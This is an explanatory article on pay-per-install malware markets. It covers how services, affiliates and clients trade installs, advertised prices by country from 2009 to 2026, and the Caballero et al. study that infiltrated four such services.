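# Pay-per-install markets, where the spread of malware is bought

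## How a pay-per-install market works

In a pay-per-install (PPI) arrangement, one party pays another for each computer on which a program is installed. Ordinary companies use it to distribute browser toolbars and free trials, and criminals use it to spread malware. The owner of a spam program or password stealer gives the file to a PPI service, which installs it on strangers' computers and charges for each one.

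Self-propagating malware, such as a worm, can also spread without such help by using each computer it infects to look for the next one. *Pay Per Install* (2010), by the security company Symantec, described a shift away from that method. Early worms broke in through flaws in server software, and the victim's computer only had to be switched on and connected. Those flaws grew scarce, so attackers turned to browser weaknesses and trickery, which both need the victim to visit a page, click a link or open an attachment. Malware that depends on such actions spreads poorly by itself. Symantec presented PPI as the malware authors' solution, in which they pay many other people to find victims.

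A worm's spread depends on how many computers it already holds and how many vulnerable ones they can reach, while the spread of malware through paid installs depends on the buyer's budget and how many computers the sellers can deliver. Caballero, Grier and colleagues studied one such market from the inside for *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011). A buyer there worked out how many computers the money would cover, handed over the payment and the program, and soon had thousands of new infections for pennies each. The researchers concluded that it may make little sense to sort malware by how it infects computers, beyond asking whether it propagates itself. An owner who buys installs can reach victims by any method the sellers use.

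### One sale, step by step

The trade has three parties. The client pays to have its program installed, and makes its money afterwards, from click fraud, stolen card numbers and passwords, or the sale of fake antivirus software. The PPI service takes the client's money and arranges the installs. The affiliate infects computers on the service's behalf and earns a fee for each. What connects them is the downloader, or loader, a small program of the service's own that fetches and runs the clients' programs once it is on a computer. A typical sale goes like this:

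1. The client gives the service its program and the payment, and may name the countries it wants, at prices that differ from country to country.
2. The service issues the affiliate a copy of the downloader that carries the affiliate's own identifier. The affiliate gets that copy onto computers, for instance by bundling it with a popular program on a file-sharing network.
3. The downloader contacts the service, receives the programs of one or more clients and runs them. In the criminal trade this is a silent install, one without the informed consent of the computer's owner.
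4. The downloader reports back to the service under the affiliate's identifier.
5. The service credits the affiliate and pays out later, on its own schedule.

An affiliate earns credit only after the downloader has run the clients' programs and reported doing so. Researchers at the security company SecureWorks ran the file that a service named TrafCash gave its affiliates, and found the affiliate's identifier in the message that the infected computer sent back. They described this in 2009 in *The Underground Economy of the Pay-Per-Install Business*, now published by Sophos.

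The same team ran another service's file, from InstallsCash, twice, some weeks apart. The downloader was the same both times, but it first downloaded malware from the Virut and Koobface families, among others, and later TDSS, Rustock and about ten more programs. The team inferred that InstallsCash was delivering malware for whichever business partners were paying it at the time. This inference is reasonable and matches what Caballero and colleagues later found on a much larger scale.

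*The Underground Economy of the Pay-Per-Install (PPI) Business* (Kevin Stevens, SecureWorks, 2010) describes how services competed for affiliates. Earning4u, the apparent successor to InstallsCash, paid in blocks of 1,000 installs and claimed more than 1,000 registered affiliates. Dogma Millions, which admitted people by invitation, promised them 60 to 70 percent of the install price and a further 3 to 5 percent for referrals. Affiliates judged a service by how much it paid and how honestly it counted installs. They called it "shaving" when a service left some of their installs off the tally, and since the service kept the records, they could do little except leave. Many worked for several services at once.

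### What the client gets for its money

Clients pay only for unique installs, meaning one installation of a given client's program per computer, because a second copy would not let the client steal or send anything more from that computer. The total number of installs can therefore be much larger than the number of computers. Stevens reproduced one Dogma Millions affiliate's statistics page for about a month up to 23 October 2009, which listed 512,784 installs, of which 34,488, or about one in fifteen, were unique. He did not explain the gap, but repeated runs of the file on the same computers are the likely explanation.

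The client does not need to know how these computers were infected or have the skill to infect them, which is most of the appeal for the client. Some affiliates specialise in bundling, others in web pages that exploit a flaw in the visitor's browser, and others in tricking people into running a file. The service pays them all on the same evidence, a confirmed report from the downloader. In the fake security software schemes that Symantec researchers examined, the affiliate alone was responsible for spreading the links and files.

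The client also does not get exclusive use of the computer. Caballero and colleagues saw services install several clients' programs on one machine and saw no attempt to reserve a machine for a single client. A service would find it hard to keep a promise of exclusivity, because it generally cannot tell whether a computer already runs other malware, such as a rival service's downloader that is installing malware for the client's competitors. The client would also find it hard to check whether the service had kept its promise.

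The service also has a financial reason to install several clients' programs on the same computer, because it pays the affiliate once and can charge every client. Suppose, with invented figures, that it pays an affiliate $100 for a thousand computers and sells them to four clients at $60 each. It takes in $240 and keeps $140 before its other costs, although each client paid less than the affiliate received. Some affiliates noticed that gap and became buyers themselves. The uniqueness rule doesn't prevent these repeat sales, since a computer that one client has already bought still counts as new for the next.

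### Kinds of service

Caballero and colleagues separated direct PPI services, which infect computers themselves, from affiliate PPI services, which buy installs from affiliates and resell them. Clients may not be able to tell the two apart. Stevens described one seller, Installs Market, that took clients' programs and quoted prices by region. The seller's own chart showed an average of 483,217 unique installs a week over four weeks around the start of 2010, but Stevens did not say who infected the computers.

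An affiliate can also be a substantial operator, such as a botmaster, who controls a group of infected computers (bots) called a botnet. A botmaster can sign up as an affiliate and order the bots to fetch the downloaders of one or more services. The botmaster gives up sole control of the computers and collects a fee for each. The supply chain may well include a worm, but the client still buys its growth, because its own program doesn't infect other computers.

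A more important division is between the underground services and commercial PPI, which registered companies operate openly. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas, Elices Crespo et al., 2016) identifies the consent dialogue as the difference. A commercial service wraps a program people want, such as a free media player, in an installer that also offers other companies' software, which the user nominally agrees to install. One prompt reproduced in the paper put eight offers behind a single "express install" option. The service decided how much consent to ask for, from dialogues in which the user had to opt out to silent installs.

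Some of these firms had venture capital funding, and one of the largest reported revenue of $460 million in 2014. They use politer terms, "advertisers" for clients and "publishers" for affiliates, but work in nearly the same way as the underground services. The downloader requests offers from the service, skips any program it finds already installed, installs what the user accepts and reports the result under the affiliate's identifier. Here too, a client may not know how its affiliates deceive users or what else is installed alongside its program.

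The two kinds of service distribute largely different software. Commercial PPI carries benign programs but mainly potentially unwanted programs (PUP), such as adware, which are intrusive but not outright malicious. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, 2016) reported that the services distributing PUP were separate from the silent services described in earlier research, which distributed only malware. A later study of Android phones, *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), noted that security vendors often disagree about where PUP ends and malware begins. Even so, much of the best data comes from commercial PPI, and its prices and infection counts should not be read as facts about the underground trade.

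### Origins in adware

Both kinds of service descend from the adware business of the early 2000s. Stevens wrote that PPI began as a way to distribute advertisements, and that the file an affiliate received was originally some variety of adware. The best-documented company is 180solutions, later renamed Zango. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, FTC (2006), its programs tracked people's web use, showed them pop-up advertisements, and had reached US consumers' computers more than 70 million times. In its analysis of the case, the FTC (2006) alleged that from at least 2002 through 2005 the company relied mainly on a network of affiliates, who often recruited sub-affiliates, and that they installed the adware without adequate notice or consent. Zango blamed its affiliates for many of the deceptive practices and said it no longer used them, Redmond Channel Partner (2006)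 reported. The FTC settlement required it to pay $3 million and monitor its affiliates and sub-affiliates, so the agency evidently did not accept the use of affiliates as an excuse. Zango paid many distributors to install its own product. The PPI service added a middleman who would distribute anyone's program, and by 2009 Stevens found that most such sites were pushing spyware and malware.

Botmasters were making money from adware well before that. Jeanson James Ancheta, a young Californian, controlled a botnet built with a customised worm, rxbot. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Computer Virus Broker Arrested for Selling Armies of Infected Computers* (2005), put his income from adware affiliate programmes at roughly $60,000 for secret installs on about 400,000 compromised computers, or around 15 cents a computer. He spent part of that income on the servers that kept the scheme going.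 The indictment also alleged that he sold access to 10,000 machines for $400, or 4 cents each, to a customer who wanted to send spam. InformationWeek, in *Suspected U.S. Botnet Controller Collared By FBI*, described his income from such deals as tiny compared with the adware payments. Loudcash, one of the two firms whose adware he installed, later belonged to 180solutions, according to ABC News in *Alleged Botnet Crimes Trigger Arrests on Two Continents*. He went to prison for nearly five years. His case had nearly all the features of the later market, in that a worm infected the computers, an adware firm paid for the installs, and the worm's owner found selling installs more profitable than renting out the bots.

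### The conflict of interest

Each additional install sold on the same computer brings in another payment, but it also makes the owner more likely to notice something wrong, such as a slow machine or a stream of pop-ups, and clean the computer. Everyone with a program on it then loses out, so the seller does not bear all of the loss, as Caballero and colleagues pointed out.

In a hypothetical case, a client earns one cent a day from each infected computer, and a computer carrying only that client's program stays infected for 60 days on average. Each install is then worth 60 cents to the client. If the service installs five more programs on each computer and the average falls to 30 days, the client loses 30 cents per computer while the service collects five more fees. The client cannot prevent this and probably cannot learn why it is losing infected computers.

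There are some reasons not to crowd a computer with malware. The service's own downloader sits on the same computer, and if the computer is cleaned, the service can no longer sell it and an affiliate who is also a botmaster loses a bot. Buyers seem to have cared about crowding too. Installs Market advertised "unique clean installs", which may have meant computers free of other people's malware, although Stevens did not say so. How far any of this held services back is unknown. Caballero and colleagues argued for the conflict from the structure of the market and did not measure how much sooner a crowded computer gets cleaned.

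An install gives the client only temporary control of a computer, so the client has to keep buying replacements. The number it needs depends on the removal rate, the fraction of its infected computers that it loses each day. To maintain 10,000 computers that each stay infected for 30 days on average, a client has to buy about 333 installs a day. If crowding cuts the average to 15 days, it has to buy about 667 a day, which doubles the bill for a botnet of the same size.

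## Advertised prices by country, 2009 to 2026

The cost of those 333 replacement installs a day depends mostly on the country. At the prices Caballero and colleagues collected in 2011, they would have cost $33 to $60 a day in the United States or Britain and less than $3 a day in Asia. In September 2022 one service asked $1,000 per thousand US installs, which would bring the daily cost to $333.

Nearly all such figures are copied from rates that PPI services advertise on their own sites or on criminal forums. Some lists show what clients pay and others what affiliates earn, and the two are easy to confuse. Stevens recorded one of each, Earning4u's affiliate rates and Installs Market's client prices. Caballero and colleagues took client prices from three sellers' websites. Thomas and colleagues checked five websites every week through 2015 for commercial PPI rates.

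Two further lists date from 2012. *Russian Underground 101* (Goncharov, 2012), written for the security company Trend Micro, surveyed what Russian criminals were selling on forums and service sites. Webroot, another security company, described an invitation-only network that was recruiting affiliates in July of that year. The 2022 prices come from ruzki, a service run by Russian speakers. Pernet (2022) reported them in *Pay-per-install services provide access to thousands of compromised computers*, drawing on the research behind Sekoia's *Analysis of PrivateLoader and the associated Pay-Per-Install service*. The last row comes from *The Anatomy of an Attack* (2025), an account of two Pakistan-based networks by the security company CloudSEK. It is an average calculated from leaked records, not an advertised price.

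| Date | Service and source | Country or region | Price per thousand | Price per computer | Who pays or receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Earning4u (Stevens) | United States | $180 | $0.18 | Affiliates receive |
| | | Britain | $110 | $0.11 | Affiliates receive |
| | | Asia | $6 | $0.006 | Affiliates receive |
| 2009–10 | Installs Market (Stevens) | United States | $100 | $0.10 | Clients pay |
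| | | Europe | $30 | $0.03 | Clients pay |
| | | Asia | $7 | $0.007 | Clients pay |
| 2011 | Three sellers (Caballero and colleagues) | United States, Britain | $100–180 | $0.10–0.18 | Clients pay |
| | | Other European countries | $20–160 | $0.02–0.16 | Clients pay |
| | | Elsewhere | Under $10 (Asia $7–8) | Under $0.01 | Clients pay |
| 2012 | Russian underground (Goncharov) | Australia | $300–550 | $0.30–0.55 | Clients pay |
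| | | Italy | $200–350 | $0.20–0.35 | Clients pay |
| | | Britain | $220–300 | $0.22–0.30 | Clients pay |
| | | New Zealand | $200–250 | $0.20–0.25 | Clients pay |
| | | Spain, Germany, France | $170–250 | $0.17–0.25 | Clients pay |
| | | United States | $100–150 | $0.10–0.15 | Clients pay |
| | | Russia | $100 | $0.10 | Clients pay |
| | | European mix | $80 | $0.08 | Clients pay |
| | | Worldwide mix | $12–15 | $0.012–0.015 | Clients pay |
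| July 2012 | Invitation-only network (Webroot) | United States | $100 | $0.10 | Affiliates receive |
| | | Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany | $75 | $0.075 | Affiliates receive |
| | | European Union | $50 | $0.05 | Affiliates receive |
| 2015 | Commercial PPI, five websites (Thomas and colleagues) | United States | About $1,500 | About $1.50 | Affiliates receive |
| | | Britain | About $800 | About $0.80 | Affiliates receive |
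| | | Outside North America, Western Europe and Japan | About $20–100 | About $0.02–0.10 | Affiliates receive |
| September 2022 | ruzki (Pernet) | United States | $1,000 | $1.00 | Clients pay |
| | | Worldwide mix | $70 | $0.07 | Clients pay |
| August 2025 | Two networks (CloudSEK) | All countries | About $2,480 | About $2.48 | Unclear (revenue divided by installs) |

### Client prices and affiliate rates

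A client price can't be calculated by adding a fixed margin to an affiliate rate. The service earns the difference between the two, so a client should pay more than the affiliate receives. At the 60 to 70 percent share that Dogma Millions promised affiliates, an affiliate rate of $100 corresponds to a client price of $143 to $167. But Earning4u was paying affiliates $180 for a thousand US computers at about the time that Installs Market was charging clients $100. A service can pay affiliates more than one client pays if it sells the same computer to several clients. Some affiliates also seem to have bought installs from one service to sell to another.

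The Installs Market rows depend on how one reads the US price that Stevens gave, "$100 per 5 to 20 thousand installs per day". This probably means $100 per thousand installs, with 5,000 to 20,000 available each day, although the literal meaning is half a cent to two cents a computer. On the likelier reading, the daily quantities for the United States, Europe and Asia add up to between 55,000 and 100,000, and the seller's own chart showed an average of 69,031 installs a day. The Asian price also matches the $7 to $8 that Caballero and colleagues found a year later.

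Thomas and colleagues summarised the commercial rates as $0.10 to $1.50 per install. They described these as what software developers pay, but developers probably paid more, because the five websites published the rates to attract affiliates, who receive only a fraction of the client's bid. The range also leaves out the cheapest countries, where the advertised rate was as low as one cent.

### Dearest and cheapest

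In 2011 an install on a US or British computer cost 10 to 18 cents and one on an Asian computer cost 0.7 to 0.8 cents, a ratio of 12.5 to 26. Ruzki's two prices in 2022 were $1 and 7 cents, a ratio of about 14, but the 7 cents bought a worldwide mix, in which the client takes whatever computers the service has. Such a mix probably holds many computers from cheap countries and a few from expensive ones. The cheapest single country should therefore have cost no more than 7 cents, making the ratio between countries at least about 14.

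Goncharov's list is easier to compare with ruzki's because it also includes a worldwide mix. In 2012 a US computer cost 7 to 12.5 times as much as one from the mix, compared with 14 times at ruzki ten years later. Australia was the most expensive country in 2012, at 20 to 46 times the price of the mix. Price differences between countries were at least as wide in commercial PPI, where the US rate was 15 to 75 times the rate outside North America, Western Europe and Japan. Across the 219 regions that the five websites listed, rates ran from $0.01 to $2.09.

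### What a computer is worth to the buyer

Caballero and colleagues pointed to the client's line of business. A spam program such as Rustock needs little more than a unique internet address, which a computer in Vietnam has just as one in Ohio does. A spam sender therefore has no reason to pay 18 cents for an install when others sell for under one cent, and would probably do best with a worldwide mix. Rustock showed no preference for any country, as one would expect if its owners bought mixes, although their orders are unknown.

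A seller of fake antivirus software has to frighten people in a language they read and collect money through a payment method they have. Few computers in a poor country will produce a sale, even if they are cheap to infect.

Commercial PPI had a similar business in "speedup" tools, which show vague warnings about the computer's health until the user pays a subscription of $30 to $40. Uniblue, the maker of one such tool, advertised a 70 percent commission to affiliates, or $21 to $28 a sale. An affiliate who buys US installs at $1.50 must make a sale on one computer in every 14 to 19 to recover the cost. At 10 cents an install, one in 210 to 280 is enough. An install is worth 21 to 28 cents to this buyer in a country where one user in a hundred pays, and 2 or 3 cents where one in a thousand does. These sums use the rates offered to affiliates, so the real break-even point was probably harder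 to reach.

The owner of the computer matters more to a thief of card numbers or passwords. Goncharov wrote that a country's price depended on the chance that a businessperson or a firm there would open the malicious file, which could expose card numbers and perhaps give control of a company's network. He used this to explain why Australian computers cost more than American ones. Much of the US traffic came from pornography, so criminals thought the Australian traffic was better and used it more for card fraud. This may explain the prices of the sellers he surveyed, but in the same year the network that Webroot described paid its affiliates more for US computers than for Australian ones.

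The resale price of stolen passwords gives a rough idea of what an infected computer yields. The trade site DQ Channels reported an average price of $0.47 for a credential log, the set of passwords that malware steals from a victim. If installs in 2025 still cost what ruzki had asked in 2022, a thief who sold one log per computer would have made 40 cents on each computer from the worldwide mix and lost 53 cents on each US computer. Buyers of US installs must have had a better use for the computers, or US logs must have sold for well above the average.

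### How hard a computer is to supply

Scarcity also affects the price, but it does not explain how countries rank. Installs Market offered 5,000 to 20,000 US installs a day, 20,000 to 30,000 in Asia and 30,000 to 50,000 in Europe. US installs were the scarcest and most expensive of the three, but Asian installs were scarcer than European ones and cost less than a quarter as much. In the service's breakdown for one week in January 2010, the United States supplied more installs than any country except Vietnam, which suggests that US installs were expensive mainly because of demand. The high prices may themselves have drawn affiliates to American victims.

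Russia is an exception. Earning4u, Dogma Millions and Installs Market all refused to install anything on Russian computers, and Earning4u also excluded other former Soviet republics. Stevens gave no reason, but criminals who live in Russia may want to avoid attention from the Russian police. Goncharov still found Russian installs on sale at $100 per thousand, which was the bottom of the US range and about seven or eight times the price of the worldwide mix. Sellers who offered Russian installs could charge more because so many others refused to.

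The traffic needed for each install varies too. According to Goncharov, a thousand visitors to a web page that attacked their browsers could yield up to 50 downloads, so a seller needed at least 20 visitors for each install. In CloudSEK's records, 449 million clicks produced 1.88 million installs, or about 240 clicks for each. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a click is not a visitor and the victims in CloudSEK's records had to open a password-protected archive and run what was inside. Still, if it now takes many more people to produce one infection, installs would cost more in every country.

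### Comparing one year with another

Prices from different years and services do not form a clean time series. The US rows list about $100 in 2010, $1,500 in 2015 and $1,000 in 2022, but the 2015 figure is an affiliate rate from commercial PPI, while the 2022 figure is what a client paid for silent installs.

Prices reported in the same year can differ as much as prices reported a decade apart. In 2012, the sellers Goncharov described charged clients $300 to $550 for a thousand Australian computers, while the network Webroot described paid affiliates $75. The usual margin between what clients pay and what affiliates receive is far too small to explain a gap of four to seven times. The buyers may have wanted different things, or the sellers may have defined an install differently.

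The evidence for the underground US price is stronger. Every figure from 2009 to 2012 falls between $100 and $180 per thousand installs, on both sides of the market. Jeanson Ancheta, the Californian botmaster, earned about the same from adware firms in the mid-2000s, roughly 15 cents a computer. Ruzki's $1,000 is 5.6 to 10 times the 2009 to 2012 prices, and general inflation of about a third between 2011 and 2022 explains little of the difference. Some real increase is therefore likely, but a single seller's list is not enough to establish its size.

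Only Thomas and colleagues followed the same websites over time. In the year they covered, the US rate hardly changed and European rates fell slightly.

The 2025 figure of $2.48 per install is harder to use because the revenue and installs behind it may cover different periods. It comes from CloudSEK's totals of $4.67 million in revenue and 1.88 million installs. Digital Terminal's *CloudSEK Uncovers $4.67M Malware Network Targeting Millions Worldwide* describes data that included one network's affiliate ledger and payment history, so the figure should reflect actual payments rather than advertised prices. But TechRadar reported the installs as those of "the documented period", and the revenue may cover a longer one. If so, the true average was below $2.48.

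CloudSEK also estimated that the operation could have reached more than 10 million victims, over five times the recorded installs. CloudSEK appears to have divided the revenue by the 47-cent price of a credential log, which gives 9.9 million. If so, the company was treating the revenue as income from stolen passwords, and the $2.48 obtained by dividing it by installs is not an install price. The figure is at most weak evidence that install prices stayed in dollars rather than cents.

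List prices from 2025 and 2026 are hard to trace to anyone who saw them. An undated blog post by TecnetOne, a technology vendor, described a service that asked $5 to $50 per install, with special packages for reaching company computers or people who hold cryptocurrency. That is at least five times ruzki's US price. It is unclear how the post's author got the figures, so they are not in the table. If they are right, they probably apply to hand-picked victims and not to the bulk trade.

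### What an advertisement leaves out

An advertised price does not prove that anyone bought at that rate or that the seller could deliver. Only affiliates who delivered installs could see the exact daily prices, and Thomas and colleagues chose not to sign up as affiliates because doing so might have broken the networks' terms of service. Their best check was that people in the underground cited similar rates.

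Advertised prices also leave out discounts. Goncharov noted that regular and wholesale customers could get special offers on file encryption "and other services", and a client who orders 100,000 installs is in a good position to ask for one. But the advertised price per thousand may not hold for a very large order, which can use up a service's supply. At Installs Market's rate, 100,000 US computers would have cost $10,000, but the service supplied 5,000 to 20,000 a day, so the order would have taken its entire US output for 5 to 20 days. Ruzki advertised up to 20,000 installs a day when it launched, and Pernet had no recent data on whether it could still deliver that many.

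A paid install does not guarantee a working infection either. If the client's program crashes or antivirus software removes it after the downloader has reported the install, the client loses the fee. If 30 percent of a $100 batch of 1,000 installs fail this way, the client has paid about $143 per thousand working infections. Goncharov quoted his prices per thousand downloads, which makes it even harder to know how many working infections a buyer could expect.

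Advertised rates are also uncertain for affiliates, because a service may undercount their installs. If it leaves one in five uncounted, an advertised $180 becomes $144 for every thousand computers the affiliate infected. Earning4u could advertise the highest US rate of its time and still pay no better than a rival that counted honestly. The lists also cover only the services that publish their rates. Dogma Millions told its affiliates their percentage but not the price it was based on.

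The largest unknown is how many other clients have bought the same computer. Ruzki might sell an install to several customers at once and charged more for exclusive access, so its $1,000 price was probably for shared computers. Pernet did not say what exclusivity cost. A shared computer at $1 is a worse purchase than an exclusive one at $2 if sharing gets it cleaned more than twice as fast, and a client comparing two price lists would not know whether the computers were shared or exclusive.

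Some sellers may have no fixed price. Unit 42's *Untracked Nightmares*, published in September 2026 by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes PPI operators who auction access to each infected machine to multiple buyers. In 2015, commercial networks similarly set a minimum bid per install and let clients offer more. Under either arrangement, the price depends on competing bids that day, so a published rate is at most a starting point.

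## What researchers found by infiltrating four services

Caballero and colleagues collected clients' programs directly from the services to learn who was buying installs and what ended up on the computers, which price lists don't show. They wrote programs that imitated a downloader on an infected computer, and ran them from August 2010 to February 2011. Stevens and the Symantec researchers had earlier studied the trade by becoming affiliates, which gave them the rates, the statistics pages and the downloader.

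The team found its targets on forums where PPI services advertised for affiliates, and chose LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob. It used one name for each service because they changed brands. LoaderAdv had previously operated as iFrameDollars, iFrameCash, InstallsCash, Earning4U and GangstaBucks. So the InstallsCash file that SecureWorks ran and the Earning4U rates that Stevens copied both came from LoaderAdv.

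### How milking works

The team's programs, called milkers, fetched the clients' programs as a PPI downloader would, but did not run them. The researchers also tried to identify and omit the messages that report installs, so that no affiliate would earn money from the study.

LoaderAdv's downloader and one of GoldInstall's two requested files from web addresses written into the program, and a milker for these took about a day to build and test. Virut, Zlob and GoldInstall's other downloader first asked a control server for a list of addresses, using private protocols that were often encrypted. Those milkers took two to five days each, because the team had to extract the relevant code from the downloader and reuse it. Zlob banned one of the team's computers during testing, so the operators may have been watching for unusual visitors.

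Clients order installs by country, so a milker in one country receives only what the service sends there. To milk from several countries, the team routed its requests through Tor, a network that relays traffic through computers around the world. The requests came out in 15 countries, chosen to cover the range of advertised prices. Eleven were in Europe, counting Russia, and the others were the United States, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The team could not reach Zlob through Tor, so it milked that service from rented servers in two countries.

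The researchers then ran the files in a contained laboratory. The malware could look up internet addresses, but all its other traffic went to the laboratory's own servers, which imitated web and mail servers. The researchers grouped the files by their traffic, including the protocols used, the machines they tried to contact and the form of their requests. They named a group, or cluster, after a known malware family when its traffic matched a published report.

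| Service | Milking began | Downloads | Distinct files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoaderAdv | August 2010 | 696,714 | 4,334 |
| GoldInstall | August 2010 | 361,325 | 4,488 |
| Virut | August 2010 | 4,841 | 72 |
| Zlob | January 2011 | 504 | 259 |
| Total as published | | 1,060,895 | 9,153 |

The download figures for the four services add up to 1,063,384, slightly more than the published total, but the difference is too small to affect any finding. LoaderAdv and GoldInstall supplied more than 99 percent of the downloads, so the findings mostly describe those two services.

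Fewer than one download in a hundred was a new file, because the milkers requested files often and usually got the same one in several countries. The share of new files depends heavily on how often a milker makes requests. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Malware Downloaders*, Rossow, Dietrich and Bos (2012) recorded only 1,731 successful downloads from LoaderAdv, of which 735 were distinct files.

### What the services handed out

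The team analysed August 2010 most closely, when its milkers made 313,791 downloads. It sorted these into 57 clusters and identified the malware family for 35 of them. The resulting signatures covered 92 percent of August's downloads, but coverage fell to 86 percent in September and 77 percent in October as new clients arrived and old ones changed their programs. The signatures covered only 36 percent of the distinct files, although one unidentified program that changed often could account for many of the rest.

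The remaining 8 percent of August's downloads, about 25,000, produced no network traffic. The researchers examined 243 of these files, which appeared corrupted and did not run. If real victims' computers received the same files, those installs were useless to the client. The study does not establish whether the client paid for them.

The working programs covered most of the ways to make money from an infected computer, including spam, click fraud, fake antivirus software, password theft, adware and attacks that flood a website with traffic. Seven of the 20 most-milked families came from more than one service, and the researchers concluded that clients did not feel tied to a single supplier. That is plausible, but four of the seven are weaker evidence for it. Palevo2, Zbot and Spyeye are kits, and the study also marks Alureon, another name for Tdss, as one. Many unrelated criminals buy kits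 to build their own botnets, so two services may have had different customers using the same kit. The remaining three families are Grum, Otlard and Harebot, and only Harebot came from three services.

The timing of distribution varied with the malware's purpose. Click-fraud programs were on offer almost continuously, while flooding programs appeared in bursts, perhaps because their owners bought computers when a customer ordered an attack. Rustock, a spam program, was available every day in August, perhaps because its owners were replacing the computers they lost each day. Two other spam families, Grum and Pushdo, appeared only for short periods. At one LoaderAdv address, Zbot was available for only 11 hours.

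### Countries and altered files

Most families were distributed mainly in particular countries or regions, but Rustock went everywhere. Securitysuite and Ertfor, both fake antivirus programs, and the adware SmartAdsSolutions went mainly to Europe and the United States. Gleishug, a click-fraud program, went to a single country.

These preferences cover only the 15 countries the team sampled. The only Asian countries in the sample were Japan, South Korea and Russia, so it left out Vietnam, a leading source of Installs Market's installs. The study therefore provides little evidence about who bought the cheapest computers. One of GoldInstall's downloaders also ignored location, so clients could not choose countries through it.

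Clients also had to keep "repacking" their malware, which changes the file but not what it does, because antivirus software can recognise a known file by its fingerprint. In August, malware families had a new version at least every 11 days on average. For the ten families the researchers downloaded most often, the average was 6.5 days, but one slow family raised it considerably, and the median was about three days. Securitysuite changed roughly every nine hours and Rustock every two days.

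The client usually did this work, which added a running cost on top of the price of installs. The service did the same for its affiliates' downloaders. When the team asked Zlob for one affiliate's downloader 27 times in a row, it got 27 different files. The number of distinct files is a poor guide to the number of clients, since Securitysuite accounted for 100 files in August.

### Affiliates who bought installs

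Some of the files that the milkers collected were themselves PPI downloaders, so affiliates of one service were buying installs from another. Each downloader contained an identifier that told the team which affiliate it belonged to. LoaderAdv's affiliate 701, for example, had GoldInstall distribute his LoaderAdv downloader for four days. LoaderAdv owed him a fee for every computer GoldInstall supplied.

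The likely motive was arbitrage, buying at one price and selling at a higher one. In their conference slides, Caballero and colleagues gave the example of a service that paid affiliates $60 for a thousand Greek computers while another charged clients $40. An affiliate who buys from the second service and sells to the first makes $20 per thousand if the first credits every computer. But a service pays only for computers that are new to it, so if it already has a third of them, it pays only $40 and the affiliate makes no profit. Such price gaps can persist because overselling lets a service pay affiliates more than any one client pays.

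Some affiliates bought installs from the service they sold to. Affiliate 515 of LoaderAdv used the service to distribute his own copy of LoaderAdv's downloader in Europe and Brazil for a total of 20 hours, and two GoldInstall affiliates did the same with GoldInstall. This is harder to explain, because any computer that LoaderAdv could supply was already running its downloader. The researchers suspected that the service could detect this and would not credit both affiliates. The short duration may mean that the scheme was unprofitable, but the researchers could not see the affiliate's account.

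A GoldInstall affiliate called "e4u" bought installs from both GoldInstall and LoaderAdv. The buyer may have been an ordinary affiliate, but the name probably stands for Earning4u, LoaderAdv's brand at the time, so LoaderAdv's own operators may have been buying installs from GoldInstall.

This resale doesn't infect any new computers. A computer that GoldInstall sells to a LoaderAdv affiliate counts as an install at both services, so adding up the services' reported installs would overstate the number of infected computers.

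### The download tree

The researchers also ran a single LoaderAdv downloader and let it fetch and run any program, with a person watching and limits on its traffic. They drew the result as a download tree, in which each program branches into the programs it installed.

Within ten minutes the computer was running Rustock and Pushdo, which send spam, and Zbot and Torpig, which steal information. It also had both of GoldInstall's downloaders, each of which could download programs from more clients. The published diagram leaves out several programs for clarity. The slides show a tree of 12 programs installed in less than five minutes.

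This was a single observation of one downloader, but it shows how an owner who ran one bad file could end up with programs from many criminal businesses, some of which had no dealings with the affiliate who tricked the owner. The client whose program arrived first was sharing the computer with others almost at once.

The tree also makes malware harder to count. An analyst who runs one suspicious file with internet access may attribute to it the behaviour of everything it downloads. Caballero and colleagues warned that this mistake can distort statistics on how common each malware family is. Those statistics presumably include the kind of ranking behind the study's best-known finding.

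### Did 12 of the top 20 families buy installs?

According to the abstract, 12 of the world's 20 most prevalent malware families "employ PPI services to buy infections". The ranking came from the security company FireEye and covered families seen on its own network between April and June 2010. The team checked which of them appeared in its August downloads from LoaderAdv, GoldInstall and Virut. The check did not include Zlob, the fourth service, because its milker did not start until January.

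| Rank | Family | Share of FireEye's observations | Type, as the study lists it | Milked in August 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Palevo | 7.50% | Flooding attacks, information theft (kit) | Yes |
| 2 | Hiloti | 4.69% | Downloader/PPI | Yes |
| 3 | Zbot | 3.62% | Information theft (kit) | Yes |
| 4 | FakeRean | 3.47% | Fake antivirus | Yes |
| 5 | Onlinegames | 2.94% | Information theft | Unclear |
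| 6 | Rustock | 2.66% | Spam | Yes |
| 7 | Ldpinch | 2.64% | Information theft (kit) | Unclear |
| 8 | Renos | 2.58% | Fake antivirus | Unclear |
| 9 | Zlob | 2.54% | Fake software | Yes |
| 10 | AutoIt | 2.53% | Downloader/PPI | No |
| 11 | Conficker | 2.48% | Worm | No |
| 12 | Opachki | 1.95% | Click fraud | Yes |
| 13 | Buzus | 1.91% | Information theft | No |
| 14 | Koobface | 1.17% | Downloader | No |
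| 15 | Alureon | 1.16% | Downloader (kit) | Yes |
| 16 | Bredolab | 1.15% | Downloader/PPI (kit) | Yes |
| 17 | Piptea | 1.13% | Downloader/PPI | Yes |
| 18 | Ertfor | 0.91% | Fake antivirus | Yes |
| 19 | Virut | 0.91% | Downloader/PPI | Yes |
| 20 | Storm 2.0 | 0.80% | Spam | No |

After hearing from FireEye, the team concluded that three of the names were probably generic antivirus labels rather than specific families. Without them, the result is 12 of 17. But one of them, Renos, may have been a real family, since Rossow and colleagues later tracked a downloader they called Renos/Artro, which had its own servers.

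Half of the 12 were in the distribution business themselves. The study labels Hiloti, Bredolab, Piptea and Virut as downloaders or PPI programs and Alureon as a downloader, and Zlob was one of the four services. A PPI service that buys from another may be buying computers to resell, or an affiliate may have placed the order for arbitrage without the service's involvement. It is unclear from the study whether another service distributed Virut or the team counted it because they had infiltrated Virut.

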